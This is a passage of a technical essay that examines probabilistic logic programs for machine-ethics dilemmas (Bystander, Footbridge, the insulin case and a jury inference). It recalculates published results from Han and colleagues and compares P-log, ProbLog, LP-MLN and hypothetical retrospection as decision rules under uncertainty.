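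Normalisation can hide a mistake. Baral and colleagues give a program that assigns probability 1/2 to each of three exclusive values. It runs without an error but returns 1/3 for each value instead of 1/2. They call such a program incoherent and give conditions that a programmer can check to avoid some of these errors.

With five people there are 4⁵ = 1,024 worlds. All five die in 32 of them, whose weights add up to 0.64⁵, or about 0.107.

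### Why Hank watches

Han and colleagues let the decision-making program query P-log directly. The rule for watching produces the outcome `end(die(5), Pr)`, where Pr is the probability that all five die. The rule for throwing the switch produces `ni_kill(1)`, one unintended killing. Two posterior preferences then multiply Pr by five and compare the result with one death. Hank throws the switch if Pr is greater than 1/5 and watches if it is smaller.

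With the numbers above, the probability that all five die is 0.107. Five times that is 0.54, so Hank watches. If a person who gets help dies with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, each person's risk of dying rises to 0.76 and the probability that all five die rises to 0.254. Five times that is 1.27, so Hank throws the switch. Han and colleagues conclude that the system must account for the level of uncertainty to decide appropriately.

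That conclusion is surely right, but the rule they use to reach it is not. It counts the outcome in which all five die and ignores those in which one, two, three or four do. The 2012 paper doesn't list these outcomes, but their probabilities follow from its numbers:

| People who die if Hank watches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.340 | 0.302 | 0.107 |
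| Deaths × probability | 0 | 0.054 | 0.382 | 1.019 | 1.208 | 0.537 |

The bottom row adds up to 3.2 expected deaths, which is also five times 0.64. The program uses only the last entry. By expected deaths, Hank should throw the switch, because watching leads to 3.2 deaths and throwing the switch leads to one. Watching also leads to at least two deaths with probability 0.94. Even if help always worked, throwing the switch would still lead to fewer expected deaths, because on average two of the five people would get no help and die.

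The 2012 rule compares one death with N × 0.64ᴺ, where N is the number of people on the track, each with the same 0.64 risk of dying. This product is 0.64 for one person, peaks at 0.82 for two and then falls, so it never reaches 1. The rule would therefore have Hank watch even if a hundred people were on the track, 64 of whom would die on average. No plausible view about killing and letting die has that result. A programmer who thinks Hank shouldn't simply compare the numbers, because he would kill the one but only let the five die, could instead give less weight to each death he allows.

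The probability that all five die also depends on the program's assumption that each person's chance of getting help is independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that either all five help one another, with probability 0.6, or nobody helps anybody. Each person still dies with probability 0.64, and the expected number of deaths is still 3.2. But the probability that all five die is now 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4⁵, or 0.406, and the program throws the switch.

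Leaving numbers out can also change the choice. If the programmer deletes lines 6 and 8, indifference sets both probabilities to 1/2. Each person then dies with probability 0.75, all five die with probability 0.237, and Hank again throws the switch, although nobody has supplied an estimate to support this.

The main fault is easily repaired by querying the probability of each person's death separately and adding the five answers, which gives the expected number of deaths whether or not the deaths are independent. P-log can already do this. It answered the original query correctly, but that query left out most of the deaths. The revised Footbridge program, which ranks acts by expected utility, uses the same all-five figure.

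### Observing a death and causing one

If somebody finds the first person dead on the track, the programmer adds the observation `obs(die(1) = true)`, which P-log translates into an integrity constraint that rejects every world in which that person survives. In the four-world table, this leaves one world with help (weight 0.24) and one without (weight 0.40). After normalisation, the probability that the person got help is 0.24 / 0.64, or 0.375, down from 0.6, because an unhelped person is more likely to die.

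Baral and colleagues prove that adding an observation to a coherent program gives the same probabilities as the standard definition of conditional probability, as long as the observed event had a probability above zero.

Suppose that somebody kills the first person deliberately. The programmer writes `do(die(1) = true)` instead. This makes the death true and switches off the random selection in line 5 for that person, so lines 7 and 8 no longer affect the weights. Two worlds remain, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The probability that the person got help stays at 0.6, because killing someone is no evidence about whether anyone helped him beforehand.

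An agent choosing an act needs to calculate the probability of an outcome by treating the act as an intervention. If its program recorded the act as an observation, it would treat the act as evidence about its causes, and might count the resulting change in the probability of those causes as an effect of the act. A jury working backward from a death to what somebody did needs to treat the death as an observation.

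The distinction comes from Judea Pearl, whose method QUALM adapts. QUALM blocks every rule that concludes the altered event, but P-log blocks only random selections. The difference matters when ordinary rules define the event. Suppose the programmer adds a rule that derives `all_die` from the five deaths, then writes `do(all_die = false)`. The ordinary rule still applies, so any world in which all five die contains a contradiction and is eliminated, just as it would be if someone had only observed that not everyone died. The probability that the first person got help rises from 0.6 to 0.627, although an intervention on a later event should not change it.

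Observations can only remove worlds, but other additions to a P-log program can create them, which Baral and colleagues regard as one of the language's distinguishing features. A programmer might write that Hank's switch works unless it is rusty, and that a rusty switch works or fails at random. Since nothing in the program implies rust, there is only one world, and the switch works in it, so the probability that it works is 1. When Hank learns that the switch is rusty, adding that fact creates a second world in which the switch fails, and the probability that it works drops to 1/2. Ordinary conditioning could not make that change, because it can never raise the probability of an event from zero. Default negation thus lets a program ignore an exception until there is some reason to consider it, but it also leaves the agent certain that the switch will work until it has information about rust.

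### ProbLog, weighted rules and intervals

ProbLog, another probabilistic logic language, puts all the chance into independent facts. Its version of the Bystander program might look like this:

```
0.6 :: helped(P).
0.4 :: help_fails(P).
die(P)  ←  not helped(P).
die(P)  ←  helped(P), help_fails(P).
```

The number before each fact is its probability. Ordinary rules now derive dying from these facts, so it is no longer random in itself, but each person still dies with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The extra fact `help_fails` represents the unspecified circumstance that determines whether help is enough. P-log leaves this circumstance implicit in a probability statement.

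*Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (Lee and Wang, 2016) describes ProbLog as working only if every combination of chance facts leads to a single complete model. The Bystander rules meet this condition, but the two lines about the man and the rock in the five-line Footbridge program do not, because they allow two answer sets.

P-log accepts these lines. Neither object is a random attribute, so each world has weight 1, and normalisation gives each world a probability of 1/2. Ian's program would then contain a probability that he is standing next to a man, though nobody estimated that probability.

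Lee and Wang propose a more general language, LP-MLN, in which any rule can carry a weight. Rules with infinite weight are hard and work like ordinary rules, while the others are soft, so a world may break them. To find a world's weight, the computer adds up the weights of the soft rules that hold in it and raises e to that power, then normalises as P-log does. In their example, two sources disagree about a bird called Jo. One source, with weight 2, reports that Jo is resident, and the other, with weight 1, that Jo is migratory. A hard rule states that no bird is both. An ordinary logic program containing both reports and this rule would have no answer set. LP-MLN gives probability 0.67 to the first report being right, 0.24 to the second and 0.09 to neither. This method would be useful to an agent whose witnesses contradict one another.

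LP-MLN's weights are harder to interpret than P-log's numbers. The effect of a weight depends on the other rules, and a weight of 2 doesn't mean that a source is right twice as often as one with weight 1. Lee and Wang show that a programmer can convert probabilities into weights by taking logarithms. They use this method to translate every well-defined ProbLog program and a large part of P-log into LP-MLN without changing the probabilities.

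Another approach, the credal semantics, gives every statement a lower and an upper probability instead of choosing between answer sets. The lower probability is the total probability of the combinations of chance facts for which the statement holds in every answer set, and the upper is the total for those in which it holds in at least one. These correspond to the sceptical and credulous ways of evaluating a counterfactual. For the man beside Ian, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which accurately reflects what the two lines imply. This interval helps Ian only if he has a rule for acting on intervals, such as planning for the worst case.

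### When an added effect changes its cause

Splitting probability equally among answer sets can also give answers that make no causal sense. Suppose the programmer adds that a man beside Ian will either shout or freeze:

```
shout   ←  man_near, not freeze.
freeze  ←  man_near, not shout.
```

The program now has three answer sets, one with a rock, one with a man who shouts and one with a man who freezes. P-log gives each a probability of 1/3, so the probability that a man is there rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the programmer has only described what a man might do next and nobody has learned anything about the object. If someone then intervenes to prevent the shout by deleting the rule for it, two answer sets remain and the probability falls back to 1/2.

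*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* identifies this fault in both P-log and LP-MLN. In its example, Anna and Kilian may each hear a doorbell, and only one of them answers it. The probability that Anna answers is 5/12, but it rises to 1/2 when the program also covers which of two visitors eats a bar of chocolate she would give them. This violates the principle that accounting for additional, unobserved effects should not change beliefs about their causes.

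The paper's remedy is to work through the program in causal order. Statements that depend on one another in a loop form a group, and the computer calculates each group's probabilities before those of the groups it influences. It first gives the man and the rock a probability of 1/2 each, then splits the man's 1/2 between shouting and freezing.

| Method | Probability that a man is there | After adding shout and freeze |
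|---|---|---|
| P-log | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| ProbLog | undefined | undefined |
| LP-MLN, all rules hard | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credal semantics | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Causal order | 1/2 | 1/2 |

None of this changes the probabilities in Hank's case. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* proves that P-log's probabilities match the causal ones for every stratified ProbLog program, and the ProbLog version of Bystander is stratified because none of its statements depends on itself.

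LP-MLN does not guarantee this, because soft rules can cause the same problem without a loop. In the paper's example, a soft fact with weight ln 2 has probability 2/3 by itself. If the fact is that somebody gets help, and the programmer adds a soft rule of the same weight under which a person without help dies, the probability of help falls to 4/7. To predict the results of acts with such a program, a programmer should therefore keep the causal rules hard and limit the uncertainty to independent facts, as ProbLog does.

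The causal method corrects how probability spreads through the rules, but it cannot make the first 1/2 a good estimate, because Ian still has no evidence about whether the object is a man.

### The growing number of worlds

Each additional person on the track multiplies the number of worlds by four, so a solver that lists every world soon becomes impractical. Five people give 1,024 worlds, ten give about a million, and twenty give about a trillion.

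Lee and Wang measured this with a program that rolls several dice, each of which multiplies the number of worlds by six. The first P-log solver, which finds all the worlds, took nearly four minutes for eight dice and exceeded the ten-minute limit for nine. A second solver, which builds only the parts of the program relevant to the query, took 49 seconds for nine dice but could not handle ten dice. These times come from an old desktop computer, but a faster one could handle only a few more dice, or a few more people on the track.

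A method that is both exact and always fast is unlikely to exist. Lee and Wang show that exact inference in LP-MLN is #P-complete when no rule has alternative conclusions. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general.

One response is to sample. Lee and Wang translated the dice program into a form that Alchemy, an existing sampling program, could run. It handled a hundred dice in about 36 seconds using 1,000 samples. Such an estimate would be good enough for Hank, since with a thousand independent samples it would normally fall within about two percentage points of the true value, 0.107, and so well below his threshold of 0.2. Sampling is less suitable for rare disasters. If each of the five had an independent one in ten chance of dying, all five would die in one case out of 100,000, and a thousand samples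 would almost certainly miss it.

Another response is to look only at the most probable worlds. Hahn, Janhunen and colleagues (2022), in *plingo*, present a system that accepts programs in LP-MLN, P-log and ProbLog and solves them with clingo, a widely used answer set solver. It can find the answer sets in order of probability and stop after a number that the user chooses. This works well if a few worlds carry most of the probability, but in the Bystander program no world does. The most probable one, in which nobody gets help and all five die, has a probability of only 0.01. An approximation based on that world alone would make the death of all five certain. With the 26 most probable worlds, the estimate would be 0.048, less than half the true figure. (Both results assume that the solver normalises over the worlds it has found.)

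For a case like Hank's, it is best to avoid building complete worlds. The software that accompanies *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* turns a program into a Bayesian network, a graph that shows which quantities directly influence others, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. It calls clingo only to solve the groups of statements that form loops, and can then add up the possibilities for one quantity at a time. In the Bystander program, nothing connects one person's fate to another's, so the computer can work out each person's probability, 0.64, separately and multiply the results. For twenty people, this takes twenty short sums instead of a trillion worlds, and the answer is exact.

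That shortcut works because the model treats each of the five people separately. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a person's chances should improve as more people help, but they left this out to keep the program simple. Including it would link the people's outcomes, and the tables would have to cover combinations of helpers. A programmer could keep the tables smaller by recording only how many people help each person, provided it doesn't matter who the helpers are.

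## Choosing between acts whose outcomes are uncertain

In the revised Bystander case, only watching has uncertain results, but in the revised Footbridge case, which Han and colleagues also turned into a program, both shoving and watching do. Ian hopes that the man he shoves will land near a switch, survive and divert the trolley, but none of this is certain. To compare shoving with watching, the program needs a rule that combines all the possible results.

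### Expected utility as a posterior preference

Han and colleagues use expected utility. The programmer gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and the computer multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome and adds up the results. The agent prefers the act with the higher total:

```
Ai ≪ Aj  ←  expected_utility(Ai, U1), expected_utility(Aj, U2), U1 > U2.
```

The programmer lists the consequences that matter, and P-log supplies the probabilities. For an act A with listed consequences X, the total is

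E(A) = Σ Pr(X) × U(X).

This total is a true expected utility only if the list includes everything that matters and counts nothing twice. The system does not check this, so the programmer has to.

Using expected utility as a moral rule requires putting every kind of harm on one scale. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) objects that there is no agreed method for doing this. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, for example, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions. The rule also ignores who causes a harm, so a death that Ian causes by shoving counts the same as one he allows by watching, unless the programmer gives them different utilities.

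### Row 1 of the Footbridge table

Han and colleagues ran the program with eleven sets of probabilities and published the results in a table. In row 1, the man lands near the switch with probability 0.7 and on the track with probability 0.3. Landing on the track always kills him, and his body then stops the trolley with probability 0.4. Landing near the switch kills him with probability 0.5. If he survives, he takes revenge with probability 0.01. If nothing stops or diverts the trolley, all five people die with probability 0.168.

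| Outcome of shoving | Probability used | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man lands on track and stops trolley | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | −1 | −0.120 |
| Man lands on track, trolley continues, all five die | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.168 = 0.030 | −6 | −0.182 |
| Man lands near switch, survives and diverts trolley | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Man dies near switch, all five die | 0.5 × 0.168 = 0.084 | −5 | −0.420 |
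| Man survives and takes revenge | 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.0035 | −10 | −0.035 |

The products add up to −0.7567. Watching has only one listed outcome, the death of all five, so its expected utility is −5 × 0.168, or −0.8404. Shoving has the higher expected utility, so the program's output is that Ian should shove.

### What recalculating the table shows

The published code and table differ slightly. The corrected figures below follow from the paper's numbers by simple arithmetic, but Han and colleagues do not report them.

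The figure of 0.168 requires each of the five people to get help with probability 1/2. The printed code sets this probability to 3/5, which would make the probability that all five die 0.107. Every value for watching in the table matches 1/2, and the only ones that also match 3/5 are those where the people who get help always die. Perhaps the line with the help probability was missing when the program ran, since P-log would then have defaulted to 1/2. With 3/5, the choice in row 1 changes to "watch", whose value is −0.537 against −0.539, and the choice in row 7 also changes to "watch".

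Row 6 has a different error: it lists a revenge probability of 0.01, but its value for shoving, −1.162, requires a probability of 0.2. With 0.01, shoving comes to −0.307 and watching to −0.389, so Ian should shove. Han and colleagues compare this row with row 5 to support their reading that Ian is more likely to watch if he thinks the fall will probably kill the man. With row 6 corrected, he shoves in both rows, so the comparison no longer supports that reading.

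The reading is sensible, because a deadlier fall makes shoving worse. With the other numbers in row 6 unchanged, Ian would choose to watch instead once the probability of dying near the switch passed about 0.77. If the help probability were also 3/5, as in the code, he would choose to watch in row 6, but only narrowly (−0.190 against −0.194). A choice this sensitive to small changes is weak evidence for any general reading.

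The program itself also contains a mistake. For the outcome in which the man dies near the switch, it uses the probability that he dies if he lands there (0.5 in row 1), as though he always landed there. It should use the probability that he lands there and dies, which is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. Correcting this alone changes row 2 from "watch" to "shove", by a score of −0.375 to −0.389.

The most serious problem carries over from the Bystander program, which counts the deaths of the five only when all of them die. Here the same shortcut also omits deaths that Ian causes. In row 1, shoving kills the man with probability 0.65, but the program counts his death only in outcomes with a combined probability of 0.15. If he dies on the track and any of the five escapes the oncoming trolley, the program counts no deaths. If he dies near the switch, it never counts his death, because the utility of −5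 covers only the other five.

The last two columns of the next table include all expected deaths among the six people and keep the utility of −10 for revenge. They use a help probability of 1/2, which the published results require, but 3/5 would lead to the same choices.

| Row | Lands near switch | Dies there | Helped person dies | Revenge if alive | Published: watch | Published: shove | All deaths: watch | All deaths: shove |
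|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | −0.840 | **−0.757** | −3.50 | **−2.54** |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | **−0.389** | −0.433 | −3.00 | **−2.28** |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **−0.840** | −1.422 | −3.50 | **−3.21** |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **−0.840** | −1.805 | −3.50 | **−2.34** |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.389 | **−0.188** | −3.00 | **−0.72** |
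| 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | **−0.389** | −1.162 | −3.00 | **−2.13** |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.156 | **−0.100** | −2.50 | **−0.10** |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | **−0.156** | −0.200 | −2.50 | **−0.20** |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | −5 | **−0.2** | −5 | **−0.2** |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −5 | **−2** | −5 | **−2** |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | **−5** | −6 | **−5** | −6 |

Bold marks the better act. According to the published table, Ian should watch in six rows, but if every death counts, he should watch only in row 11. In that row, shoving is certain to save everyone, but the man will probably take revenge. Han and colleagues conclude from this row that the decision maker's own safety comes before other factors. That result depends entirely on the utility of −10, which makes revenge on Ian as bad as ten deaths. If revenge were only as bad as one death, he should shove in every row.

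The program adds up its list of outcomes correctly, but the list omits most of the deaths. These errors undermine the paper's claim that the table reasonably reflects how a decision maker or a jury would respond to different levels of uncertainty, but they don't count against expected utility as a decision rule.

### A ranking without a prohibition

The program's only integrity constraint prevents Ian from watching and shoving at once, so shoving is still an option when the acts are ranked. As a result, by Han and colleagues' account, double effect forbids the recommended act in five rows of the published table, and in ten rows if every death is counted.

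If the programmer added the constraint from the earlier trolley programs and labelled the shove an intentional killing, Ian would have to watch in all eleven rows, whatever the probabilities. Without that label, his choice would depend entirely on the probabilities. The program cannot weaken the prohibition when the risk is smaller.

It's also doubtful that double effect forbids the shove. Ian's plan requires the man to be alive, so his death would be a side effect under the counterfactual test. Han and colleagues can still say that Ian uses the man as a means, and being shoved off a high bridge is surely a harm, even to someone who survives. But the shove is certain, while the probability of death ranges from 0 to 0.65 across the table, so the programmer has to choose which of the two is the relevant harm before deciding how much risk to allow.

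### How much risk a prohibition should allow

The simplest way to extend a ban on killing to uncertain cases is to forbid any act that might kill someone. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that this would be far too restrictive. An agent under this ban could not drive a car or serve a guest food, since either could kill someone.

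A common alternative is to forbid an act only if the probability of harm exceeds some limit. The 2012 framework already allows this, because an integrity constraint may query P-log. In simplified notation, a limit of 10% would look like this:

```
false  ←  shove, pr(shoved_die, P), P > 0.1.
```

This constraint would forbid the shove in rows 1 to 6, where the man's risk of death is at least 0.19, and allow it in rows 7 to 11, where he always survives. A limit of 50% would also allow it in rows 4 and 5. The program provides no basis for choosing between the two limits, and Kolker and colleagues do not say which value is right.

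What a fixed limit permits also depends on how the programmer divides up the agent's conduct. Suppose the limit is 5% and an agent performs twenty acts, each with an independent 4% chance of killing someone. Each act is permitted, but the chance of at least one death is 56%. If the limit applies to the twenty acts together, it forbids them. But then a driver who would be allowed any single journey might not be allowed a lifetime of journeys. This seems a serious difficulty, and choosing a different limit would not remove it.

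The limit might instead rise with the good that an act would do. Kolker and colleagues warn that such a rule could turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which is what a prohibition should avoid. That worry is reasonable, but a prohibition can give way to very large benefits without giving way to every net benefit. This is the idea behind threshold deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, but that enough good can justify them. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, state a version for uncertain outcomes using the expected ratio:

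expected ratio = (lives saved × probability of saving them) / (lives ended × probability of ending them).

An act is permissible if this ratio is above a set threshold. In the original Footbridge case, the ratio is 5. In row 1 of the revised case, shoving the man saves 1.65 of the five on average and has a 0.65 probability of killing him, so the ratio is about 2.5. In row 5, it is about 13, because the man is much more likely to survive and reach the switch. A programmer who thinks that saving five does not justify killing one could therefore forbid the shove in row 1 and still allow it in row 5.

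The expected ratio and a fixed risk limit give different verdicts when many lives are at stake. With five thousand people on the track and the other probabilities unchanged, the ratio in row 1 would be over 2,500, but the man's own risk would still be 65%. A fixed limit would forbid the shove, while almost any ratio threshold would allow it. The right verdict depends on whether the prohibition protects the man from being put at great risk, or only from being put at risk for too little benefit.

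Either kind of threshold needs a fairly precise probability. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) argues that almost all real decisions lack exact probabilities, and that treating them as known is a simplification. Kolker and colleagues let the programmer use words instead of numbers, based on a scale that Sherman Kent drew up for intelligence reports. "Almost certainly not" means about 7% on that scale, with a range of 2% to 12%, so an agent with a 5% limit could not tell whether such an act was allowed.

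### How people judge risky dilemmas

Ryazanov and colleagues' 2023 paper includes four studies of whether ordinary moral judgments follow a threshold. People responded to the ratio of lives saved to lives ended rather than to the difference between them. Their judgments closely followed the expected ratio when the harm was uncertain but departed from expected value when the rescue was uncertain. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that the judgments are consistent with threshold deontology.

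Neither expected utility nor the expected ratio can explain the results of an earlier experiment by much the same team. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,019 people online and gave each person one of eight scenarios. In four of them, a man called Harry could save two people for certain by adding 25 percentage points to the risk that a group of four bystanders would die. These four scenarios differed only in the risk the bystanders already faced. In the other four, Harry could kill one bystander to reduce the risk that a group of eight would die by 25 percentage points. Participants rated whether he should act, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

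| Risk to four bystanders | Mean rating | Risk to the group of eight | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 1.55 | 25% to 0% | 0.35 |
| 25% to 50% | 1.19 | 50% to 25% | 0.33 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.89 | 75% to 50% | 0.76 |
| 75% to 100% | −0.55 | 100% to 75% | 0.81 |

Every plan saves two expected lives for each life expected to be lost. Raising the four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points adds one expected death, whatever their initial risk. An expected-utility program would therefore rate all eight plans equally, but the participants did not. They were much less willing to make the bystanders' death certain than to expose safe bystanders to a 25% risk. When the uncertainty was about the rescue, the starting probability made little difference.

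For the group of four bystanders, a limit on the final level of risk fits the ratings better than a limit on the risk that Harry adds. A programmer could forbid any plan that raises a bystander's risk of death above, say, 90%. Of the four plans that endanger this group, the limit would rule out only the one with a negative average rating. But it would also rule out all four plans in which Harry kills one bystander for certain, which had positive average ratings. Ratings for the group of four also fell from the first scenario to the third, where the limit would make no difference. People disagreed widely, with standard deviations of about three points on an eleven-point scale, so no single limit represents them all.

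The pattern became stronger when participants compared scenarios directly, so it was not just an accident of seeing one scenario at a time. It did not appear in similar choices about money. People seem to care about where a risk ends up as well as how much it grows. Whether a program should copy them is a separate question. A rise from 75% to 100% removes the bystanders' last chance of survival, but it adds no more expected deaths than a rise from 0% to 25%.

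People also replace the stated outcomes of a dilemma with their own probability estimates, even when they are told that an act will definitely have a particular result. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* reports this effect in seven studies with 968 participants in total, and the estimates influenced participants' moral judgments. Some of the resistance to shoving the man in the original Footbridge case may therefore come from doubt that his body would stop a trolley. A programmer who treats survey answers about this case as judgments about certain outcomes could build too strong a prohibition into the rules.

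### Judging a choice from each possible outcome

Hansson proposed hypothetical retrospection as a way to judge risky choices without measuring everything on one scale. The agent imagines each way its choice might turn out and asks whether the choice would still be defensible in that outcome, given what the agent knew when it chose. A choice that turns out badly was not necessarily wrong, because the agent may have had good reason to take the risk.

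Kolker and colleagues turned this idea into a computer procedure in 2023:

1. For each act, list the possible branches, meaning the ways events could unfold, with their probabilities.
2. For each branch, create an argument that the act was acceptable even though it led there.
3. Compare that argument with every argument for a different act. Branch b1 of act a1 attacks branch b2 of act a2 if b2 breaks a moral principle that b1 does not, and a2 was more likely than a1 to break it.
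4. For each act, add up the probabilities of the branches under attack. Choose the act with the lowest total.

The second condition in step 3 allows for reasonable risks. The attack fails if an act turns out badly but was less likely than the alternative to break the principle. For a utilitarian principle, the conditions become "b1 has higher utility than b2" and "a1 had higher expected utility than a2".

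Kolker and colleagues tested the procedure on a library system that must decide whether to recommend a book to a student the night before a test. The system identified the book as useful only by looking at what other students borrowed. The student passes with probability 0.54 if the system recommends the book and 0.3 if it doesn't. When only passing matters, the branch in which the system doesn't recommend the book and the student fails is attacked. Not recommending therefore scores 0.7 and recommending scores 0, so the system chooses the lower score and recommends the book.

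They then added a rule against misusing other students' data. Every branch of recommending breaks that rule, so recommending now scores 1. Silence still scores 0.7, so the system now stays silent. The rule changes the decision without anyone having to specify how many passed tests would offset a breach of privacy.

However, if utility is the only principle and all utilities share one scale, hypothetical retrospection always agrees with expected utility. Kolker and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from step 3. The act with the highest expected utility cannot come under attack, because an attack requires an alternative with a higher one. Any act with a lower expected utility must have at least one branch worse than some branch of the best act, so it comes under attack. The procedure therefore handles risk differently from expected utility only when the programmer adds another principle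 or puts some utilities in a class above the rest.

The 2023 program puts utilities in classes, which lets a programmer make one kind of good, such as a holiday, immeasurably more important than another, such as an apple. The more important good then takes priority, however small its probability. Kolker and colleagues admit that it's hard to justify giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

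In row 1 of Ian's case, the procedure's answer depends on how the programmer writes the second principle. Suppose the principles are utility, with every death counted, and a rule against killing the man. If Ian shoves him, the man dies with probability 0.65. Watching comes under attack whenever anyone dies, which has probability 0.998. Shoving therefore has the lower score, and Ian shoves. But if the rule forbids shoving people at all, every branch of shoving breaks it, so shoving scores 1 and Ian watches. The same choice between the shove and the death made the double-effect verdict uncertain.

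### The insulin case

An agent may also be uncertain which moral theory is right, or have to satisfy several people who accept different theories. The 2025 paper extends hypothetical retrospection to these cases and to plans with several steps. Its main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He must decide whether to steal some from his neighbour Carla, whose house he doesn't have permission to enter.

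In the small version of the example, Hal's next delivery arrives in two hours. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.6 each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If he steals the insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Each death has a utility of −10.

Stealing has an expected utility of −5, and waiting has −8.4 because Hal would have an 84% chance of dying. Stealing therefore maximizes expected utility. Kolker and colleagues then add an absolute theory that forbids any chance of stealing, and rank it equally with utilitarianism. The ban attacks every branch in which Hal steals, so stealing scores 1.0. Utilitarianism attacks the branches in which he waits and dies, so waiting scores 0.84. Hypothetical retrospection therefore selects waiting, which has the lower score.

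Giving the two theories equal rank makes the ban on theft almost absolute here, because an act that is certain to break a rule always scores at least 1, while waiting scores only the probability that Hal dies. If waiting killed him with probability 0.99 and stealing saved both people for certain, waiting would score 0.99 and stealing 1, so the procedure would still select waiting. It would do the same if a thousand people needed the insulin and would all die together with that probability. The procedure avoids comparing the value of lives and property, but only by ignoring how much is at stake.

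Programmers can also rank the theories. If a plan is better under a higher-ranked theory, attacks on it from lower-ranked theories fail. Kolker and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system by Ecoffet and Lehman, which chooses by a vote among theories and has the programmer give each theory a credence, or degree of belief. Ranks are easier to supply than credences, but they cannot express, for example, 60% confidence in one theory and 40% in another.

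For a larger experiment, Kolker and colleagues divided 200 minutes into ten-minute steps. In each step without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal has a 0.2 chance of being caught if he goes to Carla's house. If he gets there, he can search for the insulin and leave money for it. One theory now counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

| Theories | Plan chosen | Expected utility for Hal | Expected utility for Carla | Score of chosen plan |
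|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing, equal rank | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing without compensation | steal and leave money | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

The ban on stealing no longer changes the choice. Stealing also has a slightly higher expected utility, since the two people's utilities add up to −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting.

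Kolker and colleagues suggest that the score of 0.109 in the first row reflects outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their own rule seems to exclude this, because no other plan gives Hal better prospects and so an attack on behalf of his welfare must fail. The score is probably the chance that Carla dies, since an expected utility of −1.10 corresponds to a probability of 0.11 if each death still counts as −10.

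The ban then adds 0.128 to the score, which is presumably the probability that Hal steals anything. In most branches he dies or is arrested first. The figure for compensation fits this explanation. The larger sum covers the cost of the insulin with probability 0.7, so 30% of the thefts still break the rule. Adding 30% of 0.128 to 0.109 gives 0.147.

If that explanation is right, the ban failed to stop Hal mainly because he was unlikely to succeed. In the two-hour version, the theft is certain and the ban determines the decision. In the longer version, Hal has the same intention but usually fails, so the plan scores much better. This is a strange way for a prohibition to work, because a low chance of success does not make an attempted theft more acceptable. A rule against planning to steal would avoid the problem, but the planner would then have to evaluate Hal's intentions as well as outcomes.

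The 2025 planner can also pursue non-moral goals, subject to a budget. Without a budget, a system managing a company's investments might keep giving money to charity until the company went bankrupt. The planner discards plans whose expected cost exceeds the budget, then picks the remaining plan with the lowest moral score. If several plans tie, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

The insulin experiment ran in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but it had only 286 combinations of state and time. A plan can have exponentially many branches, and the procedure compares the branches of every plan with those of every other plan. Kolker and colleagues therefore recommend the current algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They suggest that looking only a few steps ahead, or sampling branches instead of listing them all, might make larger problems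 manageable.

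## Inferring another agent's intentions from evidence

A jury knows the outcome and has to infer what someone did and why, whereas Ian and Hal know what they intend to do but not what will result. In the jury case that Han and colleagues derived from Footbridge, a man has died and nobody saw whether Ian shoved him.

### The jury program

The program considers two clues. Ian may have been running across the bridge in a hurry, and the bridge may have been slippery. Either would make it more likely that he bumped into the man by accident. In simplified P-log notation, the program looks like this:

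```
1.  shove : {intentional, accidental}.
2.  random(running).   pr(running = true) = 0.4.
3.  random(slippery).  pr(slippery = true) = 0.4.
4.  random(shove).
5.  pr(shove = intentional | running = false, slippery = false) = 0.97.
6.  pr(shove = intentional | running = true,  slippery = false) = 0.55.
7.  pr(shove = intentional | running = false, slippery = true)  = 0.45.
8.  pr(shove = intentional | running = true,  slippery = true)  = 0.05.
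```

The two verdicts are abducibles, and each becomes available only within a certain range of probabilities:

```
expect(verdict(guilty))      ←  pr(shove = intentional, P), P > 0.95.
expect(verdict(not_guilty))  ←  pr(shove = intentional, P), P < 0.6.
```

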